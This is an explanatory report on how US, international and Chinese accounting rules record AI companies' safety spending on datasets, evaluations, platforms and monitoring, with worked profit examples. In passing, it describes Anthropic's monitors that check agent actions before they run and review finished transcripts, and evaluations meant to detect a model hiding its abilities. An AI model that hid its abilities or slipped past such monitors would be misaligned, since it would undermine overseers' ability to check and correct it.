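# How accounting and valuation conventions shape what AI firms invest in safety

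## What safety spending is and how company accounts record it

Safety spending is what AI companies spend to make their models less likely to cause harm. It covers training data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, tests of what a new model can do, software that monitors models in use, and the people and computers needed for this work. Much of this spending produces something the company can reuse, such as a dataset, a test suite or a monitoring system. These reusable resources are safety assets, whether or not they appear in the company's accounts.

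Accounting rules determine whether a company subtracts safety spending from its profit all at once, in the year it spends the money, or in portions over several years. Before tax, the timing doesn't affect cash, but it changes reported profit, which managers and investors watch closely. It is harder to tell whether the timing also affects how much AI companies spend on safety, and that depends first on what they are buying.

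### What the money buys

Companies train models for safety mainly on labeled and synthetic data. Labeled data consists of examples that people have marked, for instance as harmful requests or acceptable answers. Synthetic data is generated by a model, so the company pays for computing instead of wages. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, a team of its researchers builds methods, datasets and environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) to train the company's Claude models to be helpful, harmless and honest.

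The same team runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The company may pay just once to write an evaluation's questions or build its simulated setting, but it pays for computing time whenever it tests a new model.

Monitoring and filtering software works on models already in use, so it costs more to run as use grows. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures Anthropic has published for the AI agents that carry out tasks on its own systems. One monitor checks an agent's action before the agent takes it. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Nearly all of this checking is therefore computing rather than staff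 time, and the company must pay for it whether or not it finds a problem.

Safety spending also includes researchers' pay, though the distinction between paying people and paying for computing is becoming less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing hypotheses and running their own experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the work took 800 cumulative hours and cost roughly $18,000 in computing, or a little over $22 an hour. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week. One demonstration on one well-defined problem is thin evidence about safety research in general, but it suggests that a company could get more safety work done without increasing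 its safety payroll.

A company that uses outside testers spends money on its own staff's time as well as on any fee it may pay them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Writing those answers took Anthropic staff time. Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Preparing that access is also safety spending, but it will probably appear in the accounts as ordinary salaries.

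The remaining input is compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run models. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The company estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026.

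The 6% figure rests on best-effort labels for a single week, as the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan also quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic receives no separate invoice for safety compute, so any figure for it comes from sorting jobs after the fact. According to 凤凰网, the company also cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% does not measure total safety effort.

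Measured safety spending also depends on which activities are counted. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute. In its hypothetical example of such a disclosure, 4% of compute runs safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, and another 4% goes to research that does not advance capabilities. Counting only the research would miss half of the safety compute in the example.

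Public commitments and proposals also use different units. Gan recalls that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. The following year, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because the pledge is a share of compute and the proposal is a share of money, a safety team with many researchers and modest experiments would look small by the first measure and large by the second.

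### Spending that serves two purposes

Some spending would be hard to classify as safety or product spending even with perfect records, because it makes a model both safer and more useful to customers. The standard example is training from human feedback. The company shows people pairs of answers from its model, asks which is better, and trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Some comparisons involve dangerous requests and teach the model to decline them. Others concern whether an answer is clear, correct and responsive to the question. The company buys both kinds from the same raters, often in the same batch, and uses them all in a single round of training.

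How much a company spends on safety depends on how it counts. Suppose it pays 100 for the comparisons, and 30 of that goes on dangerous requests. Counting by topic gives 30. Counting only what the company spent beyond its commercial needs could give zero, because business customers don't want a model that embarrasses them either, and the company might have bought every comparison for that reason alone. A company could also claim the full 100 by arguing that a model that reliably does what people ask is safer overall. None of these figures is absurd, but they measure different things, so a published total for safety spending means little until the company explains which method it used.

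People who want to regulate the boundary between safety and capabilities work have the same trouble drawing it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that a limit on capabilities research would cover. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track what improves capabilities, so they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work escape the limit. A company that wants credit for its safety budget is tempted to do the opposite and count every doubtful item as safety. Two honest totals of the same firm's safety spending could therefore differ widely.

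Companies can keep their accounts without settling this dispute, because financial accounting does not sort costs by whether they make a model safer. The accounting firm Crowe, in *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), notes that US accounting rules contain no standard specific to AI. Companies instead apply older rules on research, software and intangible assets (assets without physical form). Under those rules, the treatment of an item depends on matters such as who made it and what the company bought it for, so a company can record a dataset of dangerous requests the same way as a dataset of cooking questions.

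### The three statements

A company reports its finances mainly through three statements, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). A fourth statement, on changes in shareholders' equity, matters less here.

The income statement covers a period, usually a quarter or a year. It starts with revenue and subtracts costs in stages to reach profit. The direct costs of what the company sold come off first, followed by operating expenses, which the SEC says include the cost of researching new products. The result is operating profit, before interest and income tax.

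The balance sheet shows the company's finances at a single moment. One side lists its assets, the things of value it owns, including intangible ones such as patents. The other side lists its liabilities, or what it owes, and shareholders' equity, which is what would remain if the company sold its assets and paid its debts. The two sides are equal by definition.

The cash flow statement records money coming in and going out under three headings. Operating activities are the day-to-day business, investing activities include buying and selling long-term assets, and financing activities cover borrowing, repaying loans and selling shares. A company can report a profit in a year when its cash falls, or a loss when its cash rises, because the income statement does not always record a cost when the company pays it.

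Safety spending can be either expensed or capitalized in these statements. Expensing a cost means charging all of it against profit in the period in which the company incurs it. Capitalizing a cost means recording it as an asset on the balance sheet and charging it against profit over later periods. For an intangible asset, the yearly charge is called amortization, and it spreads the cost over the asset's useful life, the period over which the company expects to use it. If the asset loses its value sooner, the company must record an impairment, which writes down the asset and immediately reduces profit by the same amount.

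US rules set tests for which treatment a company can use, and they require companies to expense most internal research. Applying both treatments to the same purchase is the easiest way to see why the difference matters.

### One dataset under two treatments

A hypothetical firm has revenue of 1,000 a year and costs of 700 a year. In the first year it also spends 120 on a safety dataset, which it expects to use for three years. The firm collects all its revenue and pays all its bills in cash within the year, and the example ignores tax for now.

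If the firm expenses the dataset, its first-year profit is 1,000 − 700 − 120 = 180. In the second and third years it still uses the dataset but records no further charge for it, so profit is 300. If the firm capitalizes the dataset, it records an asset of 120 and amortizes 40 a year, so profit is 1,000 − 700 − 40 = 260 in each of the three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
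| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Other costs | 700 | 700 | 700 | 2,100 |
| Profit, expensing the dataset | 180 | 300 | 300 | 780 |
| Profit, capitalizing the dataset | 260 | 260 | 260 | 780 |
| Dataset on the year-end balance sheet, capitalizing | 80 | 40 | 0 | |
| Net cash generated, either treatment | 180 | 300 | 300 | 780 |

Total profit is 780 under both treatments. Cash flow is also the same each year, because the buyer pays 120 for the dataset in the first year however it records the purchase. But first-year operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) is 18% if the firm expenses the dataset and 26% if it capitalizes it. Someone who looked only at profit might also conclude that the expensing firm had improved enormously in its second year, when it had only stopped buying data.

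The choice between expensing and capitalizing also affects the cash flow statement, but less. If the firm expenses the dataset, the 120 reduces operating cash flow to 180 in the first year. If it capitalizes the dataset, the accountant starts from profit of 260 and adds back the 40 of amortization, which is not a cash payment. Operating cash flow is then 300, and the 120 appears as an investing outflow. Net cash flow is 180 either way, but a reader who looks only at operating cash flow will still think the capitalizing firm had the better year.

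AI companies buy datasets more often than once every three years. If the firm buys a new dataset for 120 every year, expensing gives a profit of 180 each year. Capitalizing gives 260 in the first year, 220 in the second, when the second dataset's amortization is added to the first's, and 180 in the third, when three datasets are on the books. Capitalizing only delays the charge, so the two treatments produce the same profit from the third year on.

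The result changes if the firm doubles its purchases each year, from 120 to 240 to 480. Expensing then gives profits of 180 and 60, followed by a loss of 180 in the third year. Capitalizing gives profits of 260, 180 and 20, even though the firm has the same data and cash either way. The treatment therefore makes the most difference to reported profit at a company whose safety budget is rising quickly.

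Capitalizing exposes the firm to a later write-off. Suppose that at the start of the second year the firm replaces its model, and the dataset is useless for the new one. The firm then has to write off the 80 still on its books. Profits become 260, 220 and 300, which again add up to 780. If the same thing happens to the expensing firm, it records no loss in the second year, because it took the whole charge in the first. This is a real possibility for safety data, because users find new ways around a model's refusals and nobody can be sure how long a set of examples will stay relevant.

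The choice between the two treatments may change what a firm does, even though cash is identical under both. A manager whose bonus or public forecast depends on this year's profit may view a purchase that reduces that profit by 120 differently from one that reduces it by 40. Investors may estimate a company's value from its reported profit without adjusting for the accounting treatment. Tax law sets a separate timetable for deducting costs, and a change to that timetable does change cash flow. An asset with its own line on the balance sheet may be more visible to directors and shareholders than the same sum inside a research total.

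## How US rules treat safety data, evaluations and tools

A US company must find the accounting rule that covers an item and apply that rule's test, so it cannot just choose the treatment that makes its profit look best. Most safety spending ends up as an expense. Some purchased data and some general-purpose tools can count as assets, depending largely on whether the company will use them more than once.

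### Why companies expense research

Before 1974, some American companies charged research and development costs against profit at once, while others recorded them as an asset. In October 1974 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, issued a standard requiring companies to expense these costs as they incurred them.

The board's main reason was that a company starting a research project can't know whether the project will earn anything. The board thought the link between research spending and later gains was too loose for a recorded asset to help investors judge future earnings. A single treatment also makes companies easier to compare.

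The rule is now ASC 730 in the Accounting Standards Codification, the official collection of US accounting rules. It covers much of an AI company's safety work. If a team spends a year testing whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive, the company expenses the whole year's work, even if the method succeeds and the company uses it in every later model.

ASC 730 has an exception for items with an "alternative future use", meaning those a company buys for one research project but could also use for something else. If a laboratory buys a microscope for an experiment that fails, the laboratory still has a working microscope, so doubts about the experiment are no reason to write off the microscope.

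KPMG's accounting guide *Software data costs* (2026) gives two conditions for intangible items such as data. The company must reasonably expect, not just hope, to use the item in another way and benefit from doing so. It must also be able to use the item that way as acquired, without developing it further. KPMG's examples of another use are a future software project that the company can already identify and the maintenance of a different product.

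The exception has little effect on things a company makes itself. KPMG's *Software and website costs* (2026) gives the example of a company that needs software to study a potential drug. If its own staff write the software, the company expenses the cost without considering other uses. If it licenses software from a vendor, even software that does the same job, it expenses the licence only when the software has no alternative future use.

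### The rules for software and data

Three other parts of the codification cover items that might escape ASC 730.

ASC 350-40 covers internal-use software, which includes payroll systems but also software that customers can reach only through the company's own servers. KPMG notes that some popular generative AI applications fall into this category for that reason, so a chatbot with millions of outside users can count as internal-use software. The company expenses the software's costs until the project is far enough along, then capitalizes direct development costs, such as outside developers' fees and employees' pay for hours spent on the project. It stops capitalizing when it has finished all substantial testing. It expenses overhead, staff training and maintenance throughout.

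ASC 985-20 covers software that a company sells or licenses to customers, such as an AI model that a bank installs on its own machines. The company expenses all development costs until it establishes technological feasibility, which means it has done enough design, coding and testing to show that the product will meet its specifications. Companies usually do this by completing a working model. The company then capitalizes further costs until it releases the product, so reaching feasibility later leaves it less to capitalize. In *Accounting for AI Development Costs Under US GAAP*, written for the accounting firm EisnerAmper, Kruger (2026) expects AI developers to reach feasibility much later than other software makers, because the technology is new and the risk of failure is high.

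ASC 350-30 covers other intangible assets, including data that doesn't belong to a single research project. A company records licensed data at cost, since the licence gives it identifiable contractual rights, and amortizes it over the data's useful life. It generally expenses data it generates itself. US accounting has no specific rule for data, so these general rules for intangibles apply. According to KPMG, a task force of the board once discussed how to account for database content but reached no consensus, and the board has not returned to the subject.

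### The 2025 change to the software rules

The rules on when a company starts capitalizing internal-use software date from 1998 and are about to change. They assume that a project moves through three stages in order. The company expenses its costs in the preliminary stage, capitalizes them in the development stage and expenses them again once the software is running, apart from upgrades. Programmers now mostly work in short cycles and keep revising what they have built, so it is often unclear which stage a project has reached.

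FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (ASU 2025-06) removes the project stages. A company will start capitalizing software costs once management has authorized the project and committed the money, and once it is probable that the company will finish the software and use it as intended. Accountants call the second condition the "probable-to-complete" threshold.

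A project fails the threshold while there is significant uncertainty about its development. Such uncertainty exists if the software has novel, unique or unproven functions and the company hasn't yet shown through coding and testing that they work, or if the company hasn't settled the software's main functions or keeps changing them substantially.

One of FASB's examples shows how much work the novelty condition can exclude from capitalization. A software company approves the budget for a novel product on 1 February of the first year. Coding and testing resolve the doubts about its new functions on 1 March of the third year, and the company finishes testing on 1 April. It therefore expenses 25 months of work and capitalizes one. FASB accepts that companies selling novel software over the internet may expense most of their development costs, and calls this "a reasonable accounting outcome".

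Developers of frontier models will often be in that position, because they learn what a new model can do largely by testing it. Safety tools vary more. Some are ordinary software, such as a program that sends a model a list of questions and records the answers. Others have an unproven function, such as detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities.

The update does not specify whether a function must be new to the company or new to the world. Under KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025), a function may count as novel even if another firm has already built it, provided the company has no access to that firm's knowledge. It does not count as novel merely because the company has never built one like it. EY's *A closer look at the FASB's amended guidance* (2025) similarly suggests considering both the company's own position and well-known innovations it could readily use.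 On either reading, a company that copies a published design for a safety filter could start capitalizing costs earlier than the company that invented it.

The accounting rules are harder to apply to training an AI model than to ordinary programming. Some companies and accountants asked FASB to explain how the rules apply to training, but it declined because the question went beyond the limited changes it wanted to make. Advisers therefore argue by analogy. Kruger compares training a language model to writing code and concludes that a company can capitalize the costs of training and of validating the model's outputs during development. Part of the argument is that language models learn from code and can write it, but this is weak support because it concerns what the models do, not how companies build them. A better argument for the same conclusion is that training gives a model its functions,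 as programming does for other software.

The board also considered a much broader change, under which companies would have capitalized all direct software costs once completion of the project was probable. Investors generally disliked the idea. They told FASB that earnings are hard to compare when companies capitalize different amounts, and that capitalization gives managers too much room for judgment. Some also regard developing software for sale as a recurring operating cost. Software companies worried about the work of tracking the costs and about writing off assets they had recorded too early. The board dropped the plan, so any proposal to capitalize more safety spending would have to overcome objections from investors, even though its purpose would be to inform them.

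The new rules apply to financial years that begin after December 15, 2027, so companies that report by calendar year must follow them from 2028. A company can adopt them earlier, from the start of a financial year. It can apply them only to new costs or restate earlier years as well. It can also apply them to new costs and remove from its balance sheet the costs of unfinished projects that fail the new test. Two AI companies could therefore report similar tools differently for some time.

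### Five safety items under the rules

The table assumes a company that offers its model only through its own servers, so that ASC 350-40 applies to the model.

| Item | Likely treatment | Deciding test | Doubtful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed safety dataset | Asset if it has several uses; if it has one, usually an expense | Whether the company can use the data for something else | Whether the data will suit the next model without rework |
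| Dataset made in-house | Expense | Whether the company generated the data itself | Whether paying outside labelers counts as buying data |
| Evaluation run on one model | Expense, except perhaps for late testing before release | Whether the run falls between the start and end of capitalization | Whether the model needs the evaluation to be ready for use |
| Reusable evaluation platform | Asset if it is general-purpose and uses proven methods; expense if it serves one research project | Whether it belongs to a particular research project | Whether all model development counts as research |
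| Monitoring after release | Expense | Whether the work adds a new function | Whether blocking a new kind of misuse is a new function |

#### A licensed safety dataset

Suppose the company pays a vendor 120 for the right to use a dataset of dangerous requests paired with suitable replies. If the company wants the data for one research project and has no alternative future use for it, it expenses the 120 immediately.

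If the company wants the data only to train one commercial model, the treatment depends on when it incurs the cost. According to KPMG, the company expenses costs incurred before the model meets the conditions for capitalization. Costs incurred between that point and the model's completion become part of the model's recorded value. After completion, the data usually counts as maintenance, and the company expenses it. A contract under which the vendor supplies new examples for several years can span all three periods, so the company may expense some payments and capitalize others.

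If the company will also use the data to train its next model or to maintain an existing one, it records the data as a separate asset under ASC 350-30. It charges the yearly amortization against profit rather than adding it to the model's cost, because ASC 350-40 excludes indirect costs. But under ASC 985-20, a company that licenses its model to customers can add the amortization to the model's cost once it has established technological feasibility.

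The treatment is uncertain for data that needs work before the company can use it again. Suppose the company changes its policy on medical questions, and staff have to rewrite thousands of replies before the next model can learn from them. The data would probably fail the research test, which requires an alternative use in its present condition, but it might still pass the test for internal-use software. KPMG explains in a footnote that data has "other uses" under ASC 350-40 if the company can use it for more than one purpose, and that this differs from alternative future use. The footnote does not repeat the requirement about the data's condition.

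Even when the company can capitalize the data, it may not be able to spread the cost over the full licence term, because the data's useful life can be shorter. If users get around the trained refusals after six months and the data has no further use, a three-year licence doesn't justify amortizing the cost over three years.

#### A dataset made in-house

A company expenses the cost of having its own employees write dangerous requests and replies, no matter how often it expects to use them. The same should apply to synthetic data from its own models. *Accounting for AI Data and Consumption Cost* (Kruger, 2026) includes adding synthetic data and removing toxic or duplicate material among the preparation costs that companies expense.

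The treatment of work by outside labelers is less clear. When a contractor's staff rate answers from the company's own model, the data probably still counts as in-house, because the company is paying for help in making it. If the contractor instead writes the examples, owns them and licenses them to several AI companies, each customer has bought a right to use existing data. Changing the contract could therefore turn an expense into a possible asset, even if the examples stay the same.

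#### An evaluation run on one model

ASC 350-40 allows companies to capitalize testing, but whether an evaluation before release qualifies depends partly on its timing. If a model has novel functions, the company can't start capitalizing until tests show that they work. Early evaluations are among those tests, so the company has already expensed them by the time it has the results. The evaluations most likely to qualify are later ones, such as final checks after the company has shown that the model's main functions work.

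A company can capitalize the cost of even a late evaluation only if the cost is directly connected to the model. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* covers AI tools that help programmers, but the same limit applies to the computing behind an evaluation. In one example, a company pays for each token, the small unit of text that AI models process, and its records link the tokens to a project, so it can capitalize the charge. It also pays a fixed monthly fee for computing capacity that many projects share. It has to expense that fee, even though its usage records would let it divide the fee among the projects.

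A company whose research, products and internal work share one pool of compute, as Anthropic's do, would probably have to treat most evaluation computing as overhead. KPMG likewise excludes from capitalized costs any fees for computing capacity that the company has not dedicated to developing the software. Good records help a company capitalize a cost only when that cost is direct. Deloitte also describes an AI agent that tests new code and investigates a fault in a live system during the same session. The company can capitalize the testing if its logs separate the two tasks. Otherwise, it expenses the whole session. A company would face the same problem with an agent that tests a model for release while collecting data for a research paper.

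It is also unclear when a model is ready for its intended use. If a company's policy forbids releasing a model before it is tested for dangerous capabilities, the company can reasonably argue that the testing is part of finishing the model. An evaluation that could not delay the release looks more like research. A binding safety policy would therefore give the company a somewhat better case for capitalizing the evaluation, provided the cost met the other conditions.

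#### A reusable evaluation platform

An evaluation platform is software that loads a model, runs a series of tests and stores the scores. Because a company may use it for years, it is the strongest candidate to be recorded as an asset among the things a safety team builds for itself. But the company first has to show that the platform doesn't fall under the research rule.

EY explains that companies expense in-house software if it is a pilot or if they use it in "a particular R&D project", whether or not it has other uses. A company therefore expenses a platform it built to study one experimental model, even if the team later uses it on ten others. There is a stronger case for applying ASC 350-40 to a platform that the company built as a routine step in releasing every model. Reuse supports that treatment because it is evidence that the platform does not belong to any one project.

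This argument might fail if an auditor regards all model development as research. In its handbook's examples, KPMG uses the narrower wording about a particular project, but elsewhere in the handbook it places software "to be used in R&D" entirely under ASC 730. A tool that only researchers use would fit that description. A company could strengthen its case by showing that product teams also rely on the platform to approve releases and check live models.

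The company must then decide what counts as one software project, which FASB left undefined. EY suggests checking whether the parts of a system can function independently. The company could then capitalize a standard program for running tests as one project and treat an experimental detector of hidden abilities as another, expensing it until it works. Kruger applies a similar test to software that prepares training data, which can be a separate asset if it works independently, supports several applications, has its own useful life and can be replaced separately. Many evaluation platforms would meet those conditions, but safety training built into a model would not, because nobody can remove it and run it separately.

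The test questions are data, so the company would generally expense the ones its staff wrote, even if it capitalized the software that runs them. The recorded asset could then leave out the questions, even though they may be what makes the platform valuable.

A platform licensed from a vendor is easier to record as an asset. A company that licenses one for research expenses the licence only if the platform has no alternative future use. If the company builds a platform that it also plans to sell, ASC 985-20 applies instead.

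#### Monitoring after release

Running a monitor is an operating cost. The company pays for computing and for reviewers' time to check flagged conversations, and uses up both within the month. Kruger also counts tracking a model's performance, updating it with new data and fixing problems as operating costs, and would expense them all unless the work adds a function.

Building a new monitor is a separate software project and may qualify as an asset on its own. Retraining an existing one requires the most judgment. If the company adds recent examples so that a filter still recognises requests for malware, it is maintaining an existing function. If it teaches the filter to recognise requests about dangerous pathogens for the first time, it can argue that the filter performs a new task. Even then, the upgrade has to meet the same conditions as new software, including the one about unproven functions.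 A company that can't separate minor upgrades from maintenance at reasonable cost must expense both.

KPMG explains that a change to internal-use software counts as an upgrade only if it lets the software do something new, so a longer life is not enough. For software that customers run themselves, a change can also qualify under ASC 985-20 if it extends the product's life or makes it much easier to sell. The same retraining could therefore be an expense for a filter on the company's servers and a possible asset for a filter that it licenses to customers.

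### Where the advisers differ

KPMG wrote in February 2026 that companies generally expense the data they generate. Kruger, writing in July, would likewise always expense data made in-house for training. Kruger also wrote that companies capitalize data that serves several activities, but that passage is about purchased data. It doesn't cover a safety dataset that a company makes itself, even one used on many models.

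| | One use | Several uses |
|---|---|---|
| Made in-house | Expense | Expense |
| Purchased or licensed | Depends on the purpose and timing | Asset |

Planned reuse is therefore part of the test for recording purchased data as an asset, but it does not allow a company to record data it makes itself as one. If the company buys a dataset for 120 and plans to use it on two models, it records an asset of 120. If its staff spend 120 making an identical dataset for the same two models, profit falls by 120 in the first year.

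The same data is equally useful to a company whether it is bought or made in-house, so the rules' caution about in-house data is easier to defend on grounds of evidence. A purchase gives the company a contract and a price that an independent seller accepted, and Kruger cites such bargained transactions as reliable evidence that an asset exists and what it is worth. When employees make the data, the company knows what it spent, but no outsider has agreed that the result is worth that much.

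The advisers do disagree about data that software consults without learning from it. Suppose a filter compares requests with a licensed list of dangerous chemicals. KPMG would apply the general rule for licensed data and record the list as an asset. Kruger starts from the same rule but concludes that the company should expense the list because the list has only one use. KPMG's reading seems more consistent with the rules, since the requirement for an alternative use comes from the research standard and the company is using the list in a live product rather than in research.

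Kruger and KPMG also describe time-limited access to data differently. Kruger would spread the fee over the period of the service, whereas KPMG treats a data licence with several uses as an intangible asset and amortizes it. If the service and amortization periods are both a year, profit is the same, but only KPMG's treatment puts an intangible asset on the balance sheet.

These publications are advice and do not bind other auditors. KPMG warns that some of its positions may change as AI and software development evolve. International and Chinese rules let companies capitalize more development costs, and even US rules treat research assets differently when a company acquires them by buying another business.

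### How much capitalization would change profit

The effect on profit depends on how quickly spending grows and how long the assets last. Suppose a company spends money continuously, at a rate of S × e^(gt) at time t, where g is the continuous growth rate. With straight-line amortization over L years, each dollar produces a charge of 1/L a year until the company has charged all of it. The charge at time t comes from everything the company spent during the previous L years:

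amortization = (1/L) × ∫ S × e^(gu) du, from u = t − L to u = t

Dividing the result by current spending gives:

amortization ÷ current spending = (1 − e^(−gL)) ÷ (gL)

Today's charge equals the average rate of spending over the past L years. When spending is growing, that average is lower than the current rate, so profit is higher than it would be if the company expensed everything.

If spending quadruples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. For a six-month life, gL is 0.693 and the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.693, or about 72%. For a three-year life, gL is 4.159 and the ratio is 0.984 ÷ 4.159, or about 24%.

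| Growth in spending | Six-month life | One-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doubles every year | 85% | 72% | 42% |
| Quadruples every year | 72% | 54% | 24% |

Suppose a company has revenue of 1,000 and spends 120 on safety, and that spending quadruples every year. If it could capitalize the full amount over three years, it would charge about 28 against profit instead of 120. Profit would rise by 92, or 9.2% of revenue. If the useful life were six months instead, the charge would be about 87 and profit would rise by only 33. Managers estimate the useful life themselves, so a generous estimate could affect profit almost as much as the decision to capitalize.

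But under current US rules, the company could capitalize far less than the full 120. If licensed data and general-purpose tools made up a tenth of its safety spending, only 12 would qualify. Profit would rise by about 9 if these assets were amortized over three years and by about 3 if they were amortized over six months, less than 1% of revenue in either case. The one-tenth share is an assumption, but the true share is probably small because staff research, in-house data, most evaluations and monitoring are expensed.

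The formula assumes the company has capitalized this kind of spending for at least L years. A company that has just started capitalizing it gets a larger boost to profit at first, as in the earlier example of yearly dataset purchases.

When spending falls, the effect reverses. If spending halves every year and the assets last three years, amortization is more than three times current spending. A company that expensed everything would immediately see the full benefit of a budget cut in its profit, while a company that had capitalized the same items would still be amortizing its earlier purchases.

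## When safety assets do reach the balance sheet

US rules keep most of a safety team's work off the balance sheet, but international and Chinese rules let companies record more of what they make themselves. Under all of these rules, a company that buys another business must value the software it acquires, even if the seller expensed the full cost of writing it. AI developers that could record more of their own work have so far recorded very little.

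### What international rules allow

Listed companies in Europe, Hong Kong and many other places follow standards written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its standard on intangible assets, IAS 38, requires a company to record an intangible asset "if, and only if" it meets specified criteria. Formally, then, companies must capitalize costs that meet the criteria and expense those that don't.

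IAS 38 divides an in-house project into research and development. Research is original investigation in search of new knowledge. Development applies that knowledge to the design of a new or much improved product, tool or process before it goes into use. A company expenses all its research. It capitalizes development costs from the date on which it can show all six of the following:

1. Completing the asset, so that it is ready for use or sale, is technically feasible.
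2. The company intends to complete the asset and use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. The asset will probably bring the company future economic benefits, either from sales or by being useful internally.
5. The company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish the work.
6. The company can measure the development costs reliably.

For the evaluation platform discussed under the US rules, an approved budget, available engineers and ownership of the code would usually satisfy the second, third and fifth criteria. A working prototype is good evidence of feasibility for a standard program that runs tests, but an experimental detector of hidden abilities may remain research for years.

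The fourth criterion is harder for safety work to meet, because the benefits have to reach the company. Preventing harm to outsiders is a spillover and doesn't count, however large the benefit. The company would have to show a benefit to itself, such as outside testing fees it no longer pays or models it could not release without the platform. The second kind of benefit already qualifies under IAS 16, the board's standard on physical assets. A chemical manufacturer can record equipment that it installs to meet environmental requirements, because it couldn't make and sell its chemicals without it. IAS 16 doesn't apply to software, but the same reasoning would support recording a platform that a law or a binding company policy makes a condition of release.

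Firms can easily and reliably measure the cost of engineers who record their hours by project. The cost of computing from a shared pool is harder to measure, as it is under US rules. Like those rules, IAS 38 excludes general overhead and staff training from an asset's cost.

Suppose a company spends 10 a month on a platform for a year. For the first five months, its engineers compare ways of scoring answers without knowing whether any of them is reliable. At the start of the sixth month they have a working prototype, and the company meets all six criteria. They finish at the end of the eleventh month and spend the twelfth running the platform on a new model. The company expenses the first 50 and the last 10, and records the 60 in between as an asset. It can't add the first 50 to the asset after the project has succeeded.

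A company can record the asset only if it can say when research ended. If it can't separate research from development, it has to treat the whole project as research, so in this example it would expense all 120. Ciferi's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets Guide*, written for auditors, warns that this happens more often than companies would like. The problem is especially likely in AI development, because the same team may try a new method, build it into a tool and revise the method again within a week.

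IAS 38 applies this one test to all in-house development. Unlike US rules, it has no separate requirement to expense software built for a particular research project. It does forbid companies to record some things they create themselves as assets, including brands and customer lists, but a set of test questions is not obviously similar to either. A company could therefore argue that the questions its staff write are part of the platform's cost, whereas under US rules it would generally expense them.

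The accounting for outside labelers is also less uncertain than in the US. IFRScommunity's *Recognition and Cost of Intangible Assets (IAS 38)* distinguishes between buying an intangible asset and buying services that help a company develop one. Services fall under the rules for in-house development, so if a contractor rates answers from the company's own model, the company has to meet the six criteria before it can capitalize the fee. If the company buys a finished dataset, IAS 38 treats the price paid as enough evidence that the buyer expects to benefit.

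### The review of IAS 38

The IASB is reviewing IAS 38. Its aims, set out in *Exploring user information needs*, include making the standard more suitable for newer kinds of intangible items and new ways of using them. The board also plans to examine how well investors can compare intangibles that companies buy with those they make.

On 19 November 2026 the board decided to start two more pieces of work, according to its project page, *Intangible Assets* (2026). One is a targeted review of the tests for recording an asset, beginning with whether some of them are not working as intended. The other would improve disclosure in four areas that users of accounts identified. Twelve of the 13 members agreed. The board is also using test cases to consider changes to the definition of an intangible asset.

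None of this has changed the standard yet, and the board still has to decide the project's direction. Better disclosure of safety spending may come sooner than wider capitalization. The board has already committed to working on disclosure improvements, but its review of the tests for recording assets begins with whether they need further consideration at all.

### China's rules for data

In August 2023 China's Ministry of Finance issued interim provisions on accounting for enterprise data resources, which took effect on 1 January 2024. The provisions explain how existing Chinese standards apply to data and do not create a new kind of asset. A company that meets the usual conditions records data for its own use as an intangible asset and data held for sale as inventory. It cannot retroactively capitalize costs that it expensed before 2024.

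*中国企业数据资产入表情况跟踪报告* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 100 companies on the mainland's main stock exchanges that had recorded data worth a total of RMB 2.16 billion for 2024, the first year under the provisions. A year later, 134 companies had recorded data worth RMB 3.86 billion, according to *134家企业入表38.6亿元 数据资产化驶入快车道* (Guo and Jiang, 2026).

| How companies classified the data for 2025 | Amount (RMB million) |
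|---|---|
| Intangible assets | 3,192 |
| Development expenditure, for unfinished in-house work | 646 |
| Inventory | 22 |
| Total | 3,860 |

The development line, which has no counterpart under US rules, shows that some Chinese companies capitalize in-house data work, though on a small scale.

A few large companies account for most of the total. China Mobile recorded RMB 1,105 million of data as intangible assets, and the top five companies held about two-thirds of that category. Most of them are telecoms operators or database owners whose data has little to do with AI safety. The company whose data comes closest is iFlytek, a speech and language AI company, with RMB 315 million. Ouyang Rihui, an economist whom Guo and Jiang interviewed, attributes that amount mainly to buying high-quality data for training large models. Some of that data may be used to train models to refuse dangerous requests,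 but the published figure is not split by purpose.

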